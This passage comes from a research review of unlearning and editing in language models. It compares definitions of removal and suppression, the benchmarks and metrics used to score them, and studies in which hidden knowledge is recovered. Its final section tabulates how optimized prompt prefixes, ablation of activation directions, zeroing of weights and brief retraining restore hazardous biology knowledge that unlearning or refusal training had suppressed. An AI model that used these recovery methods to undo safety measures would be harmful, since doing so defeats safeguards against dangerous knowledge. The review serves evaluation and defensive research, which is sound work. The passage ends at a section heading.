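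Only Zhang and colleagues test erasure directly. Their dataset contains questions such as "What is John Smith's address?", and an edit succeeds if the model replies "I don't know". ROME succeeded on 85% of the questions, but it also changed half of the answers that should have stayed the same. MEMIT succeeded on 49% of the questions, and SERAC and MEND succeeded on none. They conclude that current editing methods cannot handle erasure properly.

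Even the 85% is a weaker result than "erasure" implies. The test treats "I don't know" as the new answer in an ordinary edit, so it measures whether the model gives that reply, not whether the address has gone from the weights. Zhang and colleagues also write that users cannot get around an edit to the weights, even with access to them. Users cannot simply switch off such an edit, as they could SERAC's memory, but anyone who holds the weights can also retrain them.

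## The difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it

Suppose a chatbot that used to give out a woman's phone number now replies "I don't know". The number may no longer influence the weights, which is removal, or the weights may still hold it even though the model no longer outputs it, which is suppression. Reviewers broadly accept this distinction, but they draw the line in different places.

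### Rival definitions

Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intended. Removal-intended methods are meant to erase the model's internal knowledge of the forget set. Suppression-intended methods are meant to restrict what the model outputs, though it may still encode the knowledge. Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors count as removal-intended, while refusal training, RMU and changes to the prompt count as suppression-intended.

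The scheme classifies methods by intention, which can't be determined from the weights, so it can separate methods that do similar things. For example, gradient ascent and refusal training can both change every weight in the model, yet the scheme puts them in different categories. Ren and colleagues also define unlearning in general as bringing the model's output distribution as close as possible to that of a retrained model. This definition compares only outputs, so even a perfect match could not show whether knowledge was removed or suppressed.

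Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of unlearning by how deeply the model changes. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the target under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the target also leaves a weaker trace in the model's representations (its internal activations). True forgetting requires the model to match one trained from scratch without the forget set, in both its representations and its outputs. No method they review reaches true forgetting. They compare 13 variants of gradient-based unlearning, place 12 at behavioural suppression and describe the other, Forgetting-MarI, as approaching attenuation.

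One of their reasons is that each step of training depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. Gradient ascent starts from the finished model and takes a new path instead of retracing those steps. Another is the "squeezing effect". The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Suppose a model gives the forgotten answer a probability of 0.6, a paraphrase of it 0.3 and everything else 0.1. If unlearning drives the exact answer to zero and the rest keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to 0.75. Shankar and colleagues call this a mathematical consequence of how models compute probabilities. However, the mathematics guarantees only that the probability moves to other outputs, and a developer can train the model to move it to a refusal.

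Bogen and colleagues define "removal" most narrowly, as taking data out of the training set before training or using a method that guarantees a similar result. They count methods that adjust a finished model to make some output less likely as suppression, and consider them closer to alignment (making models behave as their developers want) than to unlearning. Xu and colleagues allow that changing the weights can be an attempt at removal, but the change alone does not show that the attempt succeeded.

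Gradient ascent, the most familiar method, receives a different label in each review:

| Review | Removal | Suppression | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | The designer aims to erase internal knowledge | The designer aims only to restrict the output | Removal in intention, suppression in effect |
| Shankar and colleagues | Outputs and representations match those of a model trained without the forget set | The model does not produce the target under ordinary prompts | Behavioural suppression |
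| Bogen and colleagues | The developer trains without the data, or guarantees a similar result | The developer makes unwanted outputs less likely | Suppression |
| Xu and colleagues | Little influence remains in any test that the claim covers | The system blocks an output but may leave the influence recoverable | An attempt at removal that needs evidence |

### The target as a signal to act ignorant

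Ren and colleagues claim that gradient ascent may only suppress knowledge, even though it changes the model's weights and was meant to reverse learning. They propose that the method trains the model to recognize the target and answer badly whenever it appears in the prompt.

The training objective permits suppression without removal. The forget term rewards worse answers to the forget questions, and the retain term rewards good answers to the others. A model can satisfy both terms by recognizing the forget questions and answering only those badly, even if it still stores the facts.

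The main evidence comes from Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on questions about TOFU's fictional authors, holding some questions out. They then used gradient difference or NPO to unlearn part of the material, and compared the models' activations on forgotten, retained and never-seen questions. If unlearning had removed the facts, activations on the forgotten questions should have resembled those on the never-seen ones. Before unlearning, all three groups had similar activations. Afterwards, activations on the never-seen questions were still close to those on the retained ones, but activations on the forgotten questions formed a separate, distant cluster. Models with a more distinct cluster also reproduced fewer of the forgotten answers, although this pattern comes from only four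 combinations of model and method.

Ren, Dai and colleagues next paired an ordinary question with one about material the models were supposed to have forgotten. One prompt, for example, asked where the Eiffel Tower is and who wrote *Watermelon on the Moon*, an invented book. The models had answered the ordinary questions well when asked them alone, but they answered them worse in the paired prompts, and their activations moved towards the cluster for forgotten material.

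*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this paired test and included a retrained model for comparison. Given one question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author, the retrained model made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals refused both questions. ECO uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material and then corrupts the prompt. It classified the pair as an ordinary request and gave both correct answers, including the name it was supposed to withhold.

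A single term from the material a model was trained to forget can lower its accuracy on ordinary questions. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts that RMU had trained the model to forget. The RMU model's accuracy fell by nearly 30% in college biology and by 28% across MMLU, while the original model's accuracy generally rose slightly. RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a fixed, meaningless point, so one such term can plausibly disrupt how the model processes the whole question. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark built around overlaps between forgotten and ordinary material, found other methods relatively robust to inserted terms.

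The evidence is weaker for plain gradient ascent, although Ren and colleagues cite the paired test in explaining it. In Thaker and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent was the only method whose ordinary answers stayed stable, though they were worse to begin with. In *BLUR*, gradient ascent's score on retained TOFU questions fell only from 0.32 to 0.31 when a forgotten question accompanied them. The signal explanation therefore fits gradient difference, NPO and RMU better than it fits gradient ascent, the simple method Ren and colleagues start from.

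A model could also recognize a question without storing its answer. For example, it could single out every question about *Watermelon on the Moon* even if it had permanently lost the author's name. The separate cluster shows that the forget set still influences the weights, because a model never trained on those questions would not separate them from others. This rules out removal of the record, but does not show that anyone could recover the name.

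Ren, Dai and colleagues used their finding to build a method called GRUN, which makes the two steps explicit:

h_new = h + g(h) · φ(h)

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, φ is a correction that spoils the answer, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. Training pushes the gate towards 1 for questions about the knowledge to be forgotten and towards 0 for all others. GRUN adds a module less than 0.05% of the model's size and leaves the original weights unchanged, but achieved near-perfect unlearning scores. A method can therefore score highly on these benchmarks without removing any knowledge.

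### Four cases that test the definitions

An answer of "I don't know" is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. In the TOFU example, the retrained model described the forgotten author as renowned for historical fiction instead of answering that it didn't know him. A tidy refusal looks more like a result of refusal training than of missing data, and Xu and colleagues state that refusal alone does not establish removal.

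Unlearning can suppress a fact in the wordings used in training but leave it detectable in paraphrases. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models made-up facts, unlearned some of them and compared the results with models that had never learned those facts. Some unlearned models came close to these reference models on the training wordings. On new paraphrases, however, their loss was on average 2.82 lower for the forgotten facts than for facts they had never learned, making the forgotten facts about 17 times as probable. Of the models produced by loss-based methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, 77–87% failed a test for leftover knowledge on paraphrases. With methods that edit the weights directly, such as subtracting a task vector, the forgetting extended to new wordings, but retained knowledge was damaged.

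A model like this does not meet any definition of removal. It may not count as suppressed either, depending on what "ordinary prompts" includes. If users normally rephrase questions, the model does not reach even the lowest of Shankar and colleagues' three levels.

**A model can still complete a passage after being retrained without it.** Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of the passages. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had stayed in the data, and some passages followed predictable patterns such as counting. Stricter filters that also caught partial matches reduced the share to about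 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,000 memorized passages and another model, which also still completed a significant share after retraining.

A model can also work out a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between a "City 50337" and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food. These inferences were unreliable, especially in smaller models.

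The developer has achieved true forgetting of the deleted documents by the retraining standard, and Bogen and colleagues would agree that this is removal, yet the model still produces the target. A model can therefore meet the definition at the top of a three-level ladder without meeting the one at the bottom, so removal is not simply the stronger form of suppression that the ladder suggests. The case also shows a tension in Ren and colleagues' account. They infer from their formula that an unlearned model should reveal as little as possible about the forget set, but here a model that matched the retrained one perfectly would reveal a good deal.

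If a model recovers an answer after training on unrelated text that does not contain it, the answer probably came from the weights, and the earlier unlearning counts as suppression under all the definitions. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that an attack for recovering hidden knowledge restored at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method tested on facts from pre-training.

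Recovering knowledge from a model after unlearning shows that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed only if the test does not supply the answer. Ren and colleagues describe a finding by Chen and colleagues that attackers can make a model produce knowledge it was never trained on by directly optimizing its numerical input. A fair test therefore applies the same attack to a model retrained without the knowledge and checks whether the knowledge appears there too.

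### What each use requires

The reviews disagree most sharply about when suppression is good enough. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. Shankar and colleagues require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge and less for everything that the law usually protects:

| Target | Ren and colleagues | Shankar and colleagues | Attacker that Shankar and colleagues assume |
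|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Suppression may be enough | True forgetting | Anyone from an ordinary user to someone with the weights |
| Copyrighted text | No separate requirement | Behavioural suppression | A user who can only send prompts |
| Personal data | Removal may be necessary | Representation-level attenuation | Someone who knows the model's design and can try relearning |

Ren and colleagues argue that whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose of the request. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, so hiding the data in the model is not enough. A filter is meant to keep the model from reproducing harmful material under expected conditions of use. If suppression achieves that, they see no need to wait for a method that removes the knowledge, although they want research on removal to continue.

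Shankar and colleagues consider what an attacker can do. A publisher can show that a model copies a novel by prompting it and printing the result, so preventing that output resolves the complaint under standard conditions. Someone who wants a recipe for a toxin may work on the model's weights directly, and only removing the knowledge protects against that.

Much of the disagreement between the reviews comes from their different assumptions about access to the model. Ren and colleagues' answer is defensible for a closed chatbot with casual users, though Shankar and colleagues warn that a determined user can search automatically for prompts that defeat suppression. Once the weights are public, users are no longer limited to the expected conditions of use, and Shankar and colleagues have the better argument. But public weights also weaken their own answer on copyright, because someone with the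 weights may be able to undo the suppression and make the model output the novel.

Closed weights do not always prevent retraining. *Connecting the Dots* fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights. Customers who can fine-tune a model may be able to restore the knowledge it was trained to unlearn, so a company that sells fine-tuning should judge its unlearning by a stricter standard than a company that offers only a chat window.

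Shankar and colleagues' requirement for personal data is the hardest to defend. They ask for attenuation, which they say makes an attack harder for someone who knows the model's design but does not prevent it. By their own account, then, the woman with the phone number gets only partial protection.

The legal requirement that Ren and colleagues describe depends less on whether outsiders can access the information. If a law requires a company to remove a record, the company must do so even if no outsider could ever extract it. Bogen and colleagues agree that suppression would probably not satisfy such a law, but add that a deletion request may have nothing to do with what the model outputs.

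### Can removal be defined without naming a test?

Each verdict above relied on a test, such as a paraphrase, a second question or further training. A sceptic could therefore object that "removed" means only "passed the tests somebody ran". The strongest support for this objection is Thudi and colleagues' work on forged training logs, which implies that training with or without a given record can produce the same weights.

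Xu and colleagues largely accept that claims need tests. In their framework, a developer lists the routes by which the target could return, the kinds of access an attacker might have, and when to check. For every combination of these, the target's remaining influence must stay below a limit set in advance. The model must also remain useful enough and change little elsewhere. The claim is unsupported if any route is left untested.

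Retraining without the forgotten data provides a reference that does not depend on any particular attack. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers without one class of image, using different random seeds, and treated the variation among them as the normal range for a model that never learned the class. They then measured how similarly different models represented the forgotten images, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. Separately retrained models scored 0.80 on average. Amnesiac unlearning reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept 97.9% accuracy on the others, but its similarity score was 0.087.

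A low score means that a model differs from retrained models, but not necessarily that it retains the knowledge. The original model, which had learned the class, scored 0.58, much closer to the retrained models than amnesiac unlearning did. Information in the representations does not prove that removal failed either. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify the forgotten class from the activations of a retrained model that had never seen it. If Shankar and colleagues' demand for clean representations meant that no probe could identify the target, even retraining could fail it. It is more sensible to read the demand as requiring that a probe find no more than it would in a retrained model.

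*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that a model can retain knowledge that doesn't show in its outputs. Lee and colleagues trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs on such text, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Experiments with arithmetic gave the same pattern.

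The three models had nearly the same outputs but different training histories. The difference between removal and suppression therefore existed before anyone measured it, although further training was needed to reveal it.

A retrained reference model doesn't provide a threshold for passing, however. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt theirs from independent training runs, the loss on individual facts shifted, and a tenth of the shifts exceeded 0.93. The retrained model itself failed a fixed set of thresholds that seemed natural in 44 of 45 comparisons. They also tried lowering the scores of the answers meant to be forgotten by 10 in models that still held the facts. In 12 of the 45 comparisons, this filter passed every test that involved running the model without retraining it. No finite number of tests can show that a model has removed something, although tests can show that it hasn't.

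The reference model also depends on which data the developer leaves out of retraining. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, point out that a person who wants a model to stop reproducing a song rarely knows which documents, quotations and near-copies in the training data support it. When they tested ways of choosing the forget set, the one that nearly eliminated the requested passages also substantially suppressed passages no one had asked to remove. Bogen and colleagues raise the same difficulty with Spider-Man, where a developer must decide whether photographs of people in Halloween costumes belong in the forget set. Developers who decide differently will train different reference models, and an unlearned model could match one but not another.

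## How reviews define and measure success

Few developers can retrain a large model to see what unlearning should have produced, so most report test scores instead. Reviews broadly agree on which qualities to test but disagree about which measurements to trust. Several papers have found that methods can score well on popular tests for reasons other than successful unlearning or editing.

### The standard criteria

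Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, list four criteria for editing: reliability, generalization (which other reviews call generality), locality and portability. Each is the share of test questions that the edited model f′ passes, where f is the original model:

| Criterion | Test question x | The model passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited question | f′(x) = the new answer | Who is the prime minister? |
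| Generality | A rewording of it | f′(x) = the new answer | Who heads the government? |
| Locality | An unrelated question | f′(x) = f(x) | Who leads another country? |
| Portability | A consequence of the edit | f′(x) = the implied answer | Which party governs? |

An editing method can score high on reliability but low on portability. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tested 976 edits that moved something to a new category, such as turning a cobra into a dog, and checked whether its properties changed too, so that the cobra barks. After editing with ROME, Llama 2 7B chose the new category 78% of the time but the right new property only 43% of the time. Fine-tuning scored 98% on categories and 23% on properties, the latter no better than guessing. Nineteen people who answered the same kind of questions scored 86%, so unclear questions do not explain the low scores.

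Unlearning has five usual criteria:

- Efficacy: the model no longer produces the target. Testers compare its answers with the correct ones or measure how probable it finds them.
- Retained utility: the model still performs well elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues separate a neighbour set, which is closely related to the target, from a world set of general knowledge.
- Privacy: an attacker cannot tell that the forget set was in the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker scores texts by how familiar they seem to the model. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a training text scores higher than an unseen one, so 0.5 means the attacker is guessing.
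- Robustness: efficacy survives hostile prompts, further training or changes to the model.
- Efficiency: the method uses little time and memory. Testers often report GPU hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they ran.

The two sets of criteria match only in part:

| Editing | Unlearning | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Efficacy on the forget set | An edit has one right answer, while unlearning may allow a refusal or an invented answer |
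| Generality | Efficacy on rewordings | Many unlearning studies count this as robustness |
| Locality | Retained utility, especially on neighbours | Locality rewards unchanged answers, even wrong ones, while utility rewards correct ones |
| Portability | No standard criterion | An edit's consequences should follow, while a forgotten fact should not follow from what remains |
| No standard criterion | Privacy | An edit does not promise to hide what the model learned before |

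Editing studies also report time and memory use, but none of their four standard criteria covers robustness to an attacker. So a high editing score is not evidence that the old fact is hard to recover.

### Three ways to score an answer

Measured efficacy depends heavily on how testers score answers. ROUGE-L recall, for example, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the correct answer and the model's answer, and divides its length by that of the correct answer. One correct answer, about an invented author, is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that ends the same sentence with "Romance" matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, despite getting the only important fact wrong.

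Extraction strength measures how much of the correct answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

The Truth Ratio, which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, introduced, compares the probabilities of wrong and right answers:

R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded right answer | question)^(1/length)

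The exponent averages the probability per token, so longer answers are not at a disadvantage. Maini and colleagues reword the right answer because training may have inflated the probability of the original wording. If five wrong genres average 0.2 and the right one scores 0.8, R is 0.25, and the model is clearly more likely to give the right answer. A model that has no information about Montenegro should have an R closer to 1.

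### What a pass on each benchmark shows

For TOFU, GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, and Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. TOFU's main advantage is that these authors were not in the pre-training data, so a tester can make a clean comparison model with little compute by repeating only the fine-tuning without the authors to be forgotten.

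The forget-quality test calculates the Truth Ratio of every forgotten question for both the unlearned model and the comparison model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of these ratios. Forget quality is the p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. By convention, a model passes if the p-value is above 0.05.

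A pass means the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that none exists. The smallest task has 40 questions, so a gap of up to about 0.30 still passes. The largest has 400, which lowers the limit to about 0.10. Even so, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried passed the smallest task. On the larger tasks, the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

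TOFU measures utility by the harmonic mean of nine scores, which cover other invented authors, real authors and world facts. A single low score lowers this mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.48.

MUSE, by Shi and colleagues, tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its six criteria are no word-for-word memorization, no knowledge of the content, no privacy leakage, preserved utility, and reliable performance with larger forget sets and with repeated requests. The privacy score compares an attack on the unlearned model with the same attack on a retrained one, so it can detect both too little and too much forgetting. Passing all six is broader evidence than passing TOFU, but MUSE covers texts that a developer can list and leave out of training.

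WMDP has no retrained model for comparison. Each of its 3,668 multiple-choice questions has four options, so guessing gives 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, which corresponds to a fall in k from 52% to 8%. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, because a model must still distinguish right answers from wrong ones to avoid them consistently.

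Average scores can also hide damage to nearby subjects. In the results that Thaker and colleagues reproduce, RMU lowered the overall MMLU score only from 58.1% to 57.1% but lowered the virology score from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing.

RWKU tests whether a model can forget 200 real celebrities. It supplies their names but no forget set, and its tests include hostile prompts and membership inference attacks. It also tests whether the model keeps its knowledge about closely related people and subjects. Thaker and colleagues point out that the methods RWKU's developers tried could not both forget the celebrities and keep the related knowledge well, perhaps because the two kinds of knowledge overlap.

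The editing benchmark CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. False statements are useful because a model is unlikely to produce them before the edit. zsRE adapts a set of factual questions, each worded in several ways.

| Benchmark | Standard of comparison | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | A model that never saw the forgotten authors | The Truth Ratios on the tested questions look similar |
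| MUSE | A retrained model, for privacy | The model reproduces little of the listed texts and handles several requests |
| WMDP | Guessing, at 25% | The model cannot pick the right option |
| RWKU | The model before unlearning | The model reveals less about a person in several kinds of question |
| CounterFact | The chosen false answer | The model prefers that answer, including in rewordings |
| zsRE | The chosen new answer | The model gives that answer, including in rewordings |

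### Benchmarks that reward shortcuts

Thaker and colleagues examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgotten and retained material separately. Five benchmarks accounted for almost half the papers, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. WMDP's developers warned that relying on it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety", but some later papers did so.

Thaker and colleagues wrote a keyword filter to show how little a good score can require. It searches each TOFU question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. The filter blocked every forgotten question in the two smaller tasks and 99.7% in the largest, where it missed one case that contained only a surname. It never blocked a question that the model should answer. The filter could not pass TOFU's official test, because a fixed refusal leaves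 the Truth Ratio undefined, but many papers report simpler scores on which it would do well.

ECO, which corrupts prompts that a classifier flags as forbidden, succeeded on WMDP because the classifier had learned to rely on the word "college". The testing software puts a topic heading before each question, and many of the headings for harmless questions contain that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the headings, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance. They recommend held-out questions, so that developers cannot fit a method to the test.

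### Which metrics can tell knowledge from ignorance

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested the metrics themselves. They trained 30 small models on TOFU facts in various formats and 30 others on similar material without those facts. A faithful metric should score the first group higher. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a model with the knowledge outscores one without it.

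They also took about 400 unlearned models and tested whether low scores stayed low after quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. In a second check, they trained unlearned models and a comparison model on the forget set, and compared how fast their scores rose. The overall grade is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
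|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%++) | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The Truth Ratio detected knowledge best but poorly predicted whether forgetting would last. Extraction strength ranked first overall, though this ranking may hold only for similar models and data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the comparison on a model that handles both images and text, and BLEU, which measures overlapping phrases, ranked first.

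Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods by forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO came first with an overall score of 0.53, and gradient difference came last with 0.009. Gradient difference had the highest forgetting score, 0.97, but a comparison model that had never been trained on the data to be forgotten scored only 0.31. Gradient difference had removed far too much, which made its models easy to distinguish from a retrained one and reduced its privacy score to 0.003.

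Leaving out privacy reverses the result. The harmonic mean of the other two scores is 0.87 for gradient difference, 0.48 for SimNPO and 0.47 for the comparison model. This would rank a badly damaged model above the model that unlearning is meant to imitate.

### Inflated editing scores

Yang and colleagues found that editing tests had overstated success even more. They built QAEdit from 19,249 ordinary quiz questions and edited Llama 2 7B to answer those it had got wrong. Across six methods, the edited models answered only 38.5% correctly, compared with the 96% or so that earlier papers typically reported. The new questions were only slightly harder. On the existing zsRE benchmark, the average score across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when Yang and colleagues changed only the way they tested.

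They traced the drop by changing one part of the test at a time. These are ROME's results with Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions:

| Test conditions, each added to those above | Score |
|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.0% |
| The model builds on its own tokens, not the correct ones | 85.1% |
| Another model judges the answer, replacing a count of matching tokens | 78.3% |
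| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% |

The usual test of an edited model feeds it the correct answer token by token, so an early mistake cannot lead to others. It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. Removing that cut-off caused the largest drop in scores. One model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name correctly, then kept repeating it, and others added false statements. In some of the failures, then, the model had learned the new fact but didn't stop after stating it, though a user would still see a bad answer.

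After 1,000 successive edits, the average score across methods and models fell to about 9%, and ROME scored 0.1% on all three models. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, averaged 40.5%. Yang and colleagues did not test methods that edit through the prompt, which may do better.

### Evidence for the person who asked

None of these scores gives someone who requests deletion any evidence about their own data. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose auditability as an additional criterion. For each answer, the company compares the original model with the unlearned one:

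G = average over the answer's tokens of [log p_original − log p_unlearned]

G is ln 10, or about 2.3, if every token has become ten times less likely. The auditability score is the AUC for separating forgotten examples from retained ones by their G values. Of 11 methods tested on TOFU, none met all four criteria of auditability, privacy, forgetting and retained performance. Three methods, including NPO, failed only on retained performance, and three others, including gradient ascent, failed on auditability.

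This score shows that the model's outputs changed for the requested data, which suppression can also achieve. For example, the remedy that Tiwary and colleagues propose trains models directly to increase the gap, then has the original model draft each answer and rejects drafts with a large G. The system can score well on auditability while the company keeps the original model, with the person's data still in it, in daily use. The company also calculates the score itself, so the evidence depends on the company's honesty. Thudi and colleagues raised the same problem about training logs.

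### The evidence framework of Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues' survey of September 2026 focuses on the claim that a score supports rather than on the score itself. Their framework has five layers, each of which limits the next. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), for example, reports a model that passes TOFU, with a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 on the task of forgetting two authors. Its method, ULD, trains an assistant model to remember the forgotten authors and subtracts the assistant's token scores from those of the original model.

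| Layer | Question | Answer for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What must go, and what must stay? | Two invented authors must go, and everything else must stay |
| System scope | Which components does the request cover? | The original model and its assistant |
| Location | Where could the target be? | In the weights of both |
| Intervention | What did the method change? | The output scores, but not the original weights |
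| Claim | What do the tests support? | Answers to 40 questions resemble those of a model that never saw the authors |

Xu and colleagues then sort the evidence into six dimensions. Efficacy concerns the effect on the target, specificity the effect on unrelated information, and utility the effect on general abilities. Robustness concerns whether the target can be recovered, persistence whether the result lasts through later updates, and completeness whether the target survives anywhere. They found that TOFU does not test robustness, persistence or completeness. MUSE does not test persistence either, because after repeated requests it rechecks the model's usefulness but not whether earlier targets are still forgotten. They compare five evaluations of standalone models, and none of them tests completeness.

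As a formula, their pass rule has three conditions:

V(p, a, h) ≤ ε_p, Q(h) ≥ η and D(h) ≤ κ

V is the target's remaining influence through path p, under access condition a, at time h after unlearning. Q is the model's usefulness, and D is the change to information outside the target. The developer sets the limits ε_p, η and κ in advance. Every combination must pass, so a good average cannot make up for one failure. Inspections must also confirm any required deletions, such as removing stored copies.

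Suppose a company put the ULD model into a chatbot that also searches documents and stores summaries of conversations. The target could then reach the user through the model, the search index or the summaries. If the company tests each path under ordinary prompts, hostile prompts and access to the stored files, both immediately after unlearning and after the next update, it has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations to test. TOFU covers at most one of them, the model under ordinary prompts immediately after unlearning.

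The near-perfect score therefore does not show that the method keeps the facts out of the model's answers when a user rewords the questions, writes in another language or searches for a prompt that defeats it. Nor does it show that forgetting will survive an update, or that the search index and summaries are free of the facts. The weights still hold the facts, because this method leaves the original weights unchanged.

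Xu and colleagues also propose measuring coverage by the share of paths that the developer has tested and the share that passed. If the chatbot had four equally important paths, and the developer tested three and two passed, the shares would be 75% and 50%. Splitting one of the passed paths into two would raise them to 80% and 60% with no change to the chatbot. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and require comparisons to use the same list of paths.

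The rule is demanding, but a model can pass because the developer overlooked a path or set a generous limit. Xu and colleagues say that a pass is evidence of removal only for the paths, conditions and times tested, and is not a formal guarantee. They present the coverage figures as a way to report results, not as a finding from experiments, so how much testing a real chatbot would need is still unknown.

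### Whether Qiu and colleagues agree

Qiu and colleagues compare 18 benchmarks by task format, content and whether the model must first learn the material. Eleven involve such training, which ensures that the model has something to forget. Their table also confirms that research is concentrated on a few benchmarks. It lists 31 later studies that used TOFU and 17 that used WMDP, but none that used eight of the others.

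Their conclusions are similar to those of Xu and colleagues. They find that researchers disagree about what counts as memorization, so success may mean a refusal in one study and the answer a retrained model would give in another. They also observe that many methods only suppress knowledge on the surface. They consider attacks an imperfect check because a weak attack can miss knowledge the model still has, while a strong one can force it to produce almost anything.

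Their practical advice is narrower. The comparison helps researchers choose a benchmark that suits a task, but it does not show which benchmarks test hostile prompts, later updates or copies outside the model, the three dimensions that Xu and colleagues found missing. A developer who followed it carefully and chose TOFU for its clean comparison model could still have no evidence on any of the three.

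## Evidence that removed knowledge can be recovered

Researchers have been recovering supposedly deleted facts from language models since at least 2023. Some testers change only the prompt. Others read or alter the model's activations, store its weights less precisely, or train it further. The results are easiest to compare as a recovered share, the part of the lost accuracy that comes back:

recovered share = (accuracy after recovery − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning)

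Suppose a model answers 65% of the questions correctly before unlearning, 30% afterwards and 60% after retraining. Unlearning lowered its accuracy by 35 points and retraining restored 30 of them, or 86% of the loss.

Lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test do not distort this figure, because they shrink both differences in the same proportion. But the figure is unreliable when unlearning lowered the model's score only slightly, because dividing by a small difference magnifies chance variation. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore concentrates on WMDP's biology questions, where scores fell much more than on the cybersecurity questions.

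They applied several kinds of test to the same three models. All three started as Zephyr-7B, which answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly. RMU, NPO with a retain term, and DPO, which taught the model to refuse hazardous questions, each lowered this to between 28% and 30%. Their results give these recovered shares:

| What the testers did | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an optimized opening before the question | 70% | 47% | 58% |
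| Read the answer from intermediate layers | 6% | 26% | 56% |
| Cancelled one direction in each layer's activations | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Set a small set of weights to zero | 70% | 31% | 62% |
| Retrained on five texts from the forget set | 94% | 51% | 81% |
| Retrained on ten texts from the retain set | 92% | 66% | 80% |

A developer who read only the intermediate layers would have concluded that RMU removed nearly all the targeted knowledge. The other five tests recovered more knowledge after RMU than after plain refusal training. NPO resisted recovery best, but retraining on 1,000 texts from the retain set restored the lost accuracy in all three models. Łucki and colleagues also report that Che and colleagues attacked eight removal techniques with standard methods and found all of them vulnerable to varying degrees.

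In 2026, Shankar and colleagues still treat this study as the most comprehensive attack on unlearning. The study is now two years old and, like most of the early experiments, used a model with no more than 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Larger models may not be safer. Ren and colleagues cite work by To and colleagues in which more of the forgotten knowledge could be recovered from larger models.

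### Changing only the prompt

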